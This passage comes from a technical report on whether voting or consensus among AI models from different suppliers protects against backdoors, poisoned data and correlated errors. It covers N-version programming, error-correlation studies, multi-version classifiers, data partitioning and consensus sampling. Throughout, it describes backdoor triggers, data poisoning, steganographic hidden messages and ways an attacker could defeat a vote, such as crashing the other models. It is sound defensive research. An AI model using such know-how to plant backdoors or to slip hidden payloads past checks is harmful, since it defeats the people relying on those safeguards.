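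| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a trio | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but by far less than it would have if failures were independent. It cut the students' failures about 19-fold and the agents' only threefold. The agents' programs were better individually, but their trios failed more often than the students' trios. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different random inputs and reference programs.

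Most of the agents' joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the smallest circle containing them has the longest side as its diameter. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

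The published figures are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake that made them fail on the same 419 inputs. A program picked at random would then have a 37.5% chance of containing the mistake, and there would be a 31% chance that at least two of three programs picked at random contained it. Voting gives little protection against a mistake this common. Most of its benefit came from outvoting programs with unusual mistakes, including one program that produced more than half of all the failures.

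Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. That is reasonable if the goal is fewer bugs on average, since 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The result is less encouraging for someone worried about common-mode failure, because using a different agent made only a modest difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same agent and 55% of pairs written by different agents.

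### Ambiguous specifications

Separate teams can also fail together because the specification is unclear. Buying from more suppliers does not fix this, because the buyer gives all of them the same specification.

It is hard to tell how many of the errors in these experiments came from ambiguity. Ron and colleagues trace most of them to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake seems to have come more from difficulty, since the condition has only one correct reading. The angle formed by three points is a clearer case of ambiguity, because a program can measure it in either direction. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the rounded comparisons that the specification requires. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program, so these programs counted as failures in borderline cases.

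Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from ambiguity in the specification. An earlier experiment had already exposed unclear passages in it. But Bishop considered the specification an important source of common faults.

A more detailed specification leaves less room for misreading but makes the versions more alike. The specification in the UCLA project was 64 pages long, compared with six in the 1986 experiment, and prescribed many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson argued that the resulting designs were practically identical. A buyer who writes long, step-by-step instructions for several AI models may face the same trade-off.

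### How much of the possible gain remains?

The missile task is a single problem, so one common mistake can dominate the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest into groups of three or five that voted on each test.

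They measured what share of the possible gain each vote achieved:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{R_{\text{vote}}-R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}}-R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{single}}$ is the average reliability of the group's members, $R_{\text{vote}}$ is the reliability of their vote, and $R_{\text{independent}}$ is the reliability the vote would have had if the members had failed independently. A value of 1 means the vote reached $R_{\text{independent}}$, and 0 means voting did not improve reliability.

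Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, but fell to 0.27 and 0.24 when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt made less difference than changing the model. The choice of models also mattered. The best pair reached 0.59 in groups of three, while one pair of weak models did worse in a vote of five than its members did on average.

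No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. A buyer who only wants correct code should test the best single model before paying for several models to vote. Slightly lower reliability might be acceptable to a buyer who fears a backdoor, because a single model has no others to outvote it.

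Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same basic error of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. Counting joint failures on a limited set of tests can therefore underestimate how much the programs have in common.

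The study did not include the largest models of its time, and it used contest problems, which are tidier than most real software. The researchers regard contest problems as a favourable case for independence because the specifications are precise.

### When models answer questions

Many AI systems produce answers, such as a choice among options or a judgement about a document, rather than programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

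On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others.

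Models from the same supplier agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy had a larger effect. There, sharing a supplier raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, sharing a supplier raised agreement by about 7 points, sharing an architecture by about 8, and the same increase in accuracy by about 5.

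Accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), does so with

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.46.

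Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

In the contest programs, by contrast, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. One reason may be that the weaker models often shared simple faults that the strongest ones avoided, such as using an algorithm that was too slow. Whether better models share more mistakes or fewer therefore seems to depend on the task.

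### Results from 2026

Newer commercial models also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On the RewardBench benchmark, the errors of leading models from different suppliers had an average correlation of 0.42. The average among Google's Gemini models was 0.40, so using a second leading supplier added almost no diversity on this test. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate. The pattern was less consistent on a second benchmark. The study does not establish why leading models share so many errors.

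*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a cause in a common training step that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. It compares each open model before and after this step. The correlation between the errors of repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This shows that the step makes a model's errors more consistent between runs, but not that it makes different suppliers' models more alike.

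They also compared four small models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. For $N$ models with an average error correlation of $\rho$, they estimate the number of independent forecasters that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.40, ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2.5. The questions came from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

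In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This number is hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and all three models share the outcome. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

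A buyer would like to know in advance which models will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to predict this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, since answers with shared patterns compress better as a pair. They corrected this measure for length and character frequency, then checked whether it predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

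Pairs of models that differed more shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was modest. The average correlation was about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen with this measure of difference gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. The method needs only ordinary outputs, so a buyer could use it without knowing how the suppliers trained their models.

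### From shared errors to shared backdoors

The correlation between two models' errors, whether high or low, is not sound evidence of whether they share a backdoor.

Models without backdoors share errors too, perhaps because a question is hard, a wrong option is tempting, or both models learned the same false claim. The judges on RewardBench could have a correlation of 0.42 even if none of them contains a backdoor.

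A low correlation between two models' failures on a test does not rule out a shared backdoor either, because the test probably lacks the trigger. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of ordinary inputs, and both contain the same backdoor, whose trigger appears in one input in a million. The backdoor raises the correlation between their failures from zero to only about 0.00002. A test of 14,000 questions, about the size of the Helm set, has a 98.6% chance of not containing the trigger.

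Even a much longer test would not help with a cryptographic backdoor. Two suppliers that used the same compromised random-number library could still produce models that make quite different ordinary mistakes.

The 1986 experiment showed that, even without an attacker, the link between sharing a mistake and failing together can be weak. The four programs that compared cosines shared a mistake but rarely failed together because of it, while other programs failed together because of different mistakes. More generally, Tieman and Markou argue that diversity protects a system only if it is relevant to the kind of failure in question. For a backdoor, the relevant difference is whether the models respond to the same trigger, and none of these studies planted a backdoor.

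Error measurements still show a buyer how accurate a vote will be on ordinary inputs and how often disagreements will stop the system. They also help estimate how often a clean model will make the mistake that gives a single backdoored model a majority. For that estimate, the buyer should record which wrong answers the models choose, as well as how often they are wrong.

Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and the two clean models err independently on 5% of four-option questions. If their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, at least one clean model gives the attacker's answer 3.3% of the time. If three quarters of their errors fall on one wrong option and the attacker chooses that option as the payload, the figure rises to 7.4%. The 60% agreement on Helm suggests that errors can be about this concentrated.

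Very similar errors can also reveal that two products have a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. A buyer who sees such a result should ask both suppliers whether their products share a base model, since a backdoor in that model could reach both. Dissimilar errors are weaker evidence of independence, because further training can change a model's ordinary mistakes without removing a backdoor.

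A buyer cannot use an error correlation as the value of $\beta$, the fraction of the backdoor risk that comes from a shared route. Two models with a correlation of 0.42 may have entirely separate supply chains and make the same mistakes because the questions are hard, in which case $\beta$ could be close to zero. Conversely, $\beta$ could be close to one for two models with a correlation of 0.07 if both depend on one poorly protected software library.

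## Does voting stop backdoors in classifiers and perception systems?

Image classifiers are well suited to voting because the voting system can compare their labels directly. Researchers have built voting systems for reading road signs and for driving, and have tested them with damaged models, poisoned data and manipulated images. None of the experiments described here used a cryptographic backdoor.

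### How a multi-version classifier works

In a multi-version classifier, the models run separately, so that a fault in one cannot spread to the others. The sensors send an image to every model, each model returns a label, and the voter compares the labels. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, use these rules for a system of three models:

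- If all three are working, the voter outputs any label that at least two of them give.
- If one has stopped responding, the other two must agree. Otherwise the voter gives no output.
- If only one is still working, the voter accepts its label.

The last rule keeps the system running, but it lets an attacker with a backdoor in one model control the output by crashing the other two. A safer design would switch to a fallback when only one model is left, such as slowing the car or handing control to the driver.

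Some systems use an acceptance test instead of a vote. A main model gives an answer, a separate check tests whether that answer is plausible, and a backup model takes over if it isn't. The check might reject a speed limit of 120 km/h on a narrow street, but it would probably miss a backdoor that makes the main model read a 30 km/h sign as 50.

In any design, the part that makes the final decision must be trustworthy. Wen and colleagues assume that nobody can attack their voter. They argue that it is simple enough to build in hardware or run on formally verified software.

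The models in such a system can differ from each other, and so can their inputs. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, calls these two kinds of difference model diversity and input diversity. Model diversity is high when two models make mistakes on different inputs. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of inputs that the two models get wrong, Machida measures their overlap as

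$$\alpha=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

An overlap of 0 means the models are never wrong together. Input diversity comes from different views of the same scene, such as images from two cameras at different angles. Machida measures it with $\beta$, the probability that a model gets the second view wrong if it got the first one wrong.

Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4. Two models given the same image are then both wrong 10% of the time, and one model given two images is wrong on both 8% of the time. With two models and two images, Machida's derivation gives 5.5%.

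Input diversity, such as adding a second camera, does little against a physical trigger. A sticker on a stop sign appears in both cameras' images, so a backdoored model will probably misread both. A second camera is more useful if the trigger is digital and the attacker can tamper with only one camera's feed. For example, it would help against the signature backdoor, because a signature for one image is not valid for another.

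Using different models is also more effective for detecting mistakes than for correcting them. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained a neural network and two other kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. The neural network was the most accurate and misread 109 of 10,000 test images. All three models misread only 66, so in principle the other two could expose 43 of the network's mistakes. But a majority vote corrects a mistake only if both of the other models are right, and it introduces a new one when both give the same wrong answer. Machida concluded that a vote among three models is not always more reliable than the best model alone.

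### Traffic signs and simulated driving

Wen and colleagues combined voting with what they call rejuvenation, regularly reloading each model from a safely stored copy. They trained three different networks on German traffic signs, and each was right on 92% to 96% of test images. To imitate an attack or a hardware fault, they then inserted a random weight into the first layer of each network, which cut accuracy to between 75% and 77%.

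The paper uses these results to calculate how reliable a system would be if its models became compromised after about 25 minutes on average and it reloaded one model every five minutes.

| Number of models | Reliability without regular reloading | Reliability with regular reloading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two models did better than three because the voter gives no output when the two models disagree, and the calculation does not count this as a failure. This omission is reasonable only if the vehicle can safely do without an output.

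Wen and colleagues' reliability figures for three models are probably too high. They calculate 92.7% for three damaged models but only 88.2% for two healthy models and a damaged one, which makes little sense. The cause seems to be a misplaced bracket. The formula they quote from earlier work gives 79.9% for three damaged models, and 94.7% instead of 98.9% for three healthy ones. Correcting the error would strengthen the case for using two models.

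Wen and colleagues then tested a three-model system in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used three sizes of the same object detector, YOLOv5, and again damaged the models with random weights. Each model became compromised after eight seconds on average, in runs of about 30 seconds. When they reloaded a model every three seconds, the car had no collisions in 40 runs over eight routes. Without regular reloading, it crashed in 33 of 40 runs. On one route they also tried longer intervals. The car crashed in none of five runs with reloading every three seconds, and in three of five with reloading every nine seconds.

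Both versions of the system used voting, so the experiment shows the benefit of reloading, not voting. Voting can tolerate one damaged model, but without regular reloading a second was likely to fail before the run ended. The fallback may also have contributed to the crashes, because the car kept its previous speed and steering when the models disagreed, which is dangerous if there is an obstacle ahead.

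None of these models had a planted backdoor, and there was no attacker who could plan around the vote. The damaged sign readers were wrong on about a quarter of ordinary images, so a routine test would have exposed them, whereas a backdoored model passes such tests. Reloading wouldn't help against a dishonest supplier, because the stored copy would contain the same backdoor. The driving system also chose a compromised model for reloading with a probability of two thirds. A real system could do this only if it could identify the compromised models, and it couldn't identify a model with an undetectable backdoor.

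### Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy

Chinese security researchers have developed a related architecture called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, originally for equipment such as servers and network routers. It is a form of diverse redundancy that also replaces any component that keeps disagreeing with the rest. Its supporters say it can resist unknown flaws and backdoors because it detects disagreement between components and doesn't need to recognise an attack.

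Tests of this idea on machine-learning models used planted backdoors, but none tested a vote among independent models. In one experiment on text classifiers, researchers used three different methods to weaken the backdoor in a single model, then used the three cleaned models to train a final one. In an experiment on images, researchers added their own triggers to a backdoored model and trained it to ignore them, which also disrupted the original backdoor. They repeated this to make several models and combined the results.

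In both cases, every model descended from the same backdoored ancestor, so a vote among uncleaned copies would have returned the payload. The attacks became much less successful mainly because the researchers had cleaned the models. Such cleaning may be useful, but the experiments do not show how much protection combining the models added.

The attacks were also standard published ones that nobody had adapted to the defence. The architecture's supporters have used it in a hacking competition too, but they showed contestants only one of the models. A buyer who uses well-known commercial models cannot count on such secrecy, because an attacker can often buy access to the same models.

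### Splitting one dataset among many models

An organisation that trains its own models can get a mathematical guarantee against a small amount of poisoned data. The best-known method is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020. It splits the training set into many non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on that sample, so adding or removing one sample does not move the others.

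Suppose $n_A$ models vote for the leading answer and $n_B$ for the runner-up. Adding or removing one sample changes only one part, and therefore at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that model switches from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. If ties go to the leader, the result cannot change until more than

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}\right\rfloor$$

samples have been added or removed. For example, if 35 of 50 models say "stop sign" and 10 say "speed limit", the system can tolerate 12 such changes, after which the vote would still be 23 to 22. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so that a model changes only if its data does.

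The guarantee applies to triggered inputs too. If an attacker added at most 12 samples, the system will label the sign as it would have without them, even if the sign has the attacker's sticker on it. The owner does not have to find the poisoned samples or know what the trigger looks like.

Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of it. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the vote's answers for at least half of the test images even if an attacker added more than 500 images to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could do so against only nine added images. Their 50 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on about 1,000 images, gave the right answer by vote about 70% of the time, while an ordinary network trained on all 50,000 images can exceed 90%.

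Later versions have improved the trade-off slightly, each raising the share of test images with a guarantee by a few percentage points. Finite Aggregation (2022) trains models on overlapping combinations of smaller parts of the training data, and Run-Off Election (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers. Guarantees are still rare among defences against backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes most methods for removing backdoors as ad hoc and calls for more that offer reliable guarantees.

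A tolerance of nine or 12 samples is also small compared with many poisoning attacks. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of a 50,000-image dataset. The splitting rule would spread those 5,000 images across all 50 models, so about 100 of each model's 1,000 training images would be poisoned. Every model could then learn the same backdoor, and voting would not stop it.

An owner who knows who supplied each sample can avoid this by putting all of a contributor's samples in the same part. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) tested this approach with five contributors, one to three of them malicious. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data and put a trigger and a false label on every image it supplied. The researchers trained a separate model for each contributor, using that contributor's labelled images and the other contributors' images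 without labels.

With one attacker, a single network trained on all the traffic-sign data was right on 93.5% of clean images but only 0.5% of triggered ones. The five models together were right on 98.1% of clean images and 97.6% of triggered ones. The higher accuracy on clean images probably came from a different network and training method, not from splitting the data. On handwritten digits, where the researchers also changed the type of model, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.0% to 97.6%.

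The defence still worked when three of the five contributors were malicious. The combined models correctly classified about 97% of traffic signs with any of the three triggers. Each attacker had chosen a different false answer, so each trigger could produce at most one vote for its attacker's answer. If the three attackers had shared a trigger and a false answer, that answer could have received three of the five votes.

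The attackers also made little effort to hide. They gave all their images the same label, so a model trained on one attacker's labels probably gave almost every image that label. The system combined the votes using a method designed to handle unreliable experts, which might easily discount such a model. An attacker who knew about the vote could poison only some of the images, so the model stayed accurate until the trigger appeared. Dawson and colleagues did not test this, and their method has no formal guarantee. Sharing the unlabelled images may also let one contributor influence every model.

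A buyer who uses several suppliers faces a different problem. One owner can make sure that each sample goes to only one model, but separate suppliers may all download the same data. If a poisoned item can reach up to $d$ models, it can change $d$ votes, and the number of poisoned items that the system is guaranteed to tolerate falls to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B}{2d}\right\rfloor$$

When models from three suppliers all agree, their majority vote can tolerate one poisoned dataset if the suppliers share no data. If two of them use the same dataset, $d$ is 2 and the guarantee no longer holds, because poisoning that dataset could change two of the three votes.

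However, the guarantee covers only changes to the training data. An owner who splits a dataset usually trains every model with the same staff and tools, and may start them all from one base model, so a backdoor introduced through any of these could still reach all 50 models. Separate suppliers can at least use different staff, tools and base models.

### What TrojAI found about combining detectors

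The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, also studied ensembles, but of backdoor detectors. Research teams wrote detectors that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor, and the evaluators combined several detectors' estimates into one. The models under examination did not vote, so the results provide little direct evidence about voting among models in use. They do show how well imperfect detectors can compensate for each other's mistakes.

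The evaluators tried two ways of combining detectors on nine sets of models, covering image and language tasks. They tuned each combination on one group of models and tested it on another. In the second group, at least one combination beat the best single detector in five of the nine sets, while the best single detector did better than both in the other four. The combinations' error scores changed by 51% and 60% on average between the two groups, compared with 14% for the best single detectors, which suggests that the combinations were fitted too closely to the first group.

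Reese and colleagues used Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why combining detectors should work. In its original form, the theorem shows that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as long as each voter is right more than half the time. But the detectors' estimates were correlated, with an average correlation of about 0.68 to 0.87 depending on the set of models. The evaluators suggest that this may have caused the combinations to amplify mistakes.

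In a separate analysis of two of the sets, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than those limited to one team. In the set with three eligible teams, a combination of five detectors did almost as well as one using all 17. This supports choosing a few different components over many similar ones, although detectors that work on ordinary backdoors offer no assurance about undetectable ones.

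The report also contrasts backdoors with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Different models tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but according to Reese and colleagues, no two backdoored models share the same triggers and behaviour. This difference helps voting work against backdoors, unless one attacker plants the same trigger in several models.

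### Inputs that fool clean models

Even if none of the models has a backdoor, an attacker may be able to fool most of them with an adversarial input, which is an ordinary input with small changes designed to cause a mistake. These inputs often transfer from one model to another, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. The attacker can therefore develop the input on a substitute model, without access to any supplier.

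How well an attack transfers depends on how much the models differ. One test of dynamic heterogeneous redundancy used models trained on images processed in different ways, such as by keeping only the outlines. An attack that reduced one model's accuracy to below 1% left others above 90%. In another test, a printed patch designed to hide a person from one object detector also hid them from a second, so a simple majority vote would have missed the person even though the third detector still detected them.

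A vote also requires the attacker to get the same wrong answer from a majority of the models. Suppose an adversarial input makes each clean model give a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of the others. With three clean models, the attack wins a majority about 10% of the time. If one of the three has a backdoor and the attacker adds its trigger, the attacker needs to fool only one clean model, and the attack succeeds 36% of the time. If the input fools each clean model more than half the time, a vote does worse than a single model, as with N-version programs on very hard inputs.

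A vote protects better against an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, than against one who only wants the system to stop or to miss a pedestrian. An attacker can also design one input to fool several models at once, which reduces the benefit of using different models.

A buyer can look for adversarial inputs before relying on the system, but not for cryptographic triggers. The buyer can attack each model in turn, run the resulting images through the others, and count how often a majority gives the same wrong answer. The buyer should also attack all the models together, since a real attacker may do the same.

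## How can models that write text or code be combined?

Voting works for classifiers because models that are right give the same label. Models that write text or code rarely give identical answers, even when all the answers are good. Suppose a paragraph involves ten choices of wording, each with two equally good options. Two models that choose independently will write the same paragraph one time in 1,024, so counting identical answers would almost always give each answer one vote.

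The system could instead pick a model at random for each request and return its answer. This always produces an answer, but it does not reduce the risk. If one of three models has a backdoor and the input contains the trigger, the system returns the payload a third of the time. If each model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the model the system picks also has a 1% chance.

Checking the answers does not solve the problem either, because a harmful answer can look ordinary. A backdoored model could write a program with a security hole that no reviewer would find. It could also hide a secret message in an innocent-looking text or image (steganography). With some methods of steganography, no efficient test of the output alone can reveal the message.

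### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing the models' probabilities instead of their answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model would write that answer, even if another model wrote it. If several models were about equally likely to write an answer, a backdoor in only one of them probably didn't cause it.

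The approach builds on Vyas, Kakade and Barak's *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They trained two models on separate data and returned only what both were reasonably likely to produce, so that neither could reproduce a work that only it had seen.

The user of consensus sampling chooses the number of models $k$, the number $s$ of them to rely on as safe, and the maximum number of attempts $R$. The system does not need to know which models are the safe ones. It then works as follows:

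1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it draft an answer, $y$.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. Otherwise discard the draft and start again. After $R$ failed attempts, abstain.

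The ratio in step 3 is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. It is 1 if every model is equally likely to write the draft, and close to 0 if only one or two models would write it and $s$ is small enough to leave their probabilities out of the first average.

For example, suppose $k=3$, $s=2$ and there are three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $u$, where $u$ is the payload. One clean model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third model has a backdoor, and the input contains its trigger, so it always answers $u$.

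| Draft | Probabilities, sorted | Chance of drafting it | Average of the two smallest | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0, 0.5, 0.6 | 37% | 0.25 | 68% |
| $b$ | 0, 0.4, 0.5 | 30% | 0.20 | 67% |
| $u$ | 0, 0, 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |

The system drafts $u$ a third of the time but never returns it. Each attempt returns $a$ with probability 0.25 and $b$ with probability 0.20, so it succeeds with probability 0.45. The system abstains if all five attempts fail, which happens with probability $0.55^5$, or about 5%.

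### The guarantee

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe answers, and call the probability that a model gives an answer in $U$ its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that the system's risk, $q(U)$, is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If $r_1,\dots,r_s$ are the risks of those models, then

$$q(U)\le\frac{R}{s}\,(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_s)$$

The proof starts with the chance of drafting an answer $y$, which is the average of the probabilities that all $k$ models assign to $y$. This average is also the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so it cancels, and each attempt returns $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest. The $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any $s$ models, including the $s$ models that are safest overall. Summing over all the answers in $U$ shows that the chance of one attempt returning an unsafe answer is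 at most the average risk of those $s$ safest models. With at most $R$ attempts, the total risk is at most $R$ times that average.

If two clean models each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing unsafe code, and $R$ is 5, the system's risk is at most five in a million, whatever the third model does. The proof works for every set $U$, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can match both this one's abstention rate and its worst-case risk.

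They point out that an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models to defeat the system, which means two of the three in the example. If the second model also answered $u$, the two smallest probabilities for $u$ would be 0 and 1, and those for $a$ and $b$ would both be 0. The system would then return $u$ about 97% of the time and abstain otherwise. Setting $s=1$ would prevent this as long as one model gave $u$ a probability of 0, but a single backdoored model could then make the system abstain every time.

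Jailbreaks are harder to stop than backdoors because some "universal" jailbreaks work on many models at once. If even the safest $s$ models are likely to give an unsafe answer, the guarantee offers little protection.

### Tests with bit strings and images

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every string with equal probability, and the other made each bit a 1 slightly more often than a 0. An unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at positions that only someone with a key would know. In 20,000 trials for each setting, the method suppressed long secrets more strongly than short ones, and allowing more attempts made it abstain less often. Short secrets got through because random strings often contain them by chance, and a one-bit secret appears in half of all random strings. According to the theorem, a 16-bit secret should get through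 in no more than about 0.01% of trials with five attempts, or about two in 20,000, which is too few to measure the rate accurately.

The second test used 30 image prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and the open image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources generated images normally. The third source hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder could recover the number every time. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four.

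With only 30 prompts, a result of zero unsafe images is consistent with a true rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, and the researchers describe it as a sanity check. Both normal sources were the same model, so they assigned identical probabilities to each image. The third source assigned its own image a probability of 1, which made it stand out as much as possible. Models from different suppliers would assign less similar probabilities, and an attacker could be more careful.

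### Long answers and low overlap

The guarantee on risk holds even if the clean models have nothing in common, but the system will then always abstain. How often the system answers depends on the clean models' overlap. To calculate the overlap, take the smallest probability that any clean model gives each possible answer, and add these up. In the example, the overlap is $0.5+0.4=0.9$. With three models of which two are clean, each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap.

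Overlap tends to shrink as answers get longer. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million parameters (adjustable weights) on separate parts of the same collection of web text. Their results imply an overlap of about 85% for a typical next token. If the overlaps for each token multiplied, the overlap for a whole answer would be about 45% at five tokens, 4% at 20 tokens and one in seven million at 100 tokens.

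To reduce abstention to 5%, a system with three models might then need 12 attempts for five tokens, 140 for 20 tokens and about 44 million for 100 tokens. Apart from the computation required, at 100 tokens the theorem would limit the risk only to about 44 million times that of the clean models, which offers no protection.

The overlap may shrink more slowly in practice. A model adapts to the text so far, so two models with different punctuation habits may both continue in the style in which the answer began. Larger models may also overlap more than the roughly 70% per token found for models with 125 million parameters. On the other hand, Vyas and colleagues trained both models in each pair by the same method, whereas different suppliers would use different methods, which could reduce the overlap.

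In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on text. In one experiment, they trained two models to begin almost every answer with a different unwanted word. The system abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each.

Another experiment used four models built from the same base model, one trained on harmful medical advice and three on sound advice. With $s=1$ and 20 attempts, the system answered only two of 80 medical questions. It did much better at identifying the intent of a short command and giving the result in a fixed format, answering 326 of 360 requests.

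With $s=3$, the system answered 78 of the 80 medical questions, and only one answer was bad. The harmful model on its own gave bad answers to about half of the questions. This suggests that consensus sampling can work for ordinary text. However, the three sound models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Independently sourced models would probably overlap much less.

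Kalai and colleagues suggest designing systems for more overlap. For example, several large models could give short hints to a small model that seems unlikely to be dangerous, then check the answer it writes. This would make the small model a single point of failure, and the researchers have not tested the idea. They also describe a looser rule that multiplies the acceptance ratio by $2^L$, capped at 1. The system abstains less often under this rule, but its risk limit rises by the same factor of $2^L$.

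### Honest probabilities, leaks and lost answers

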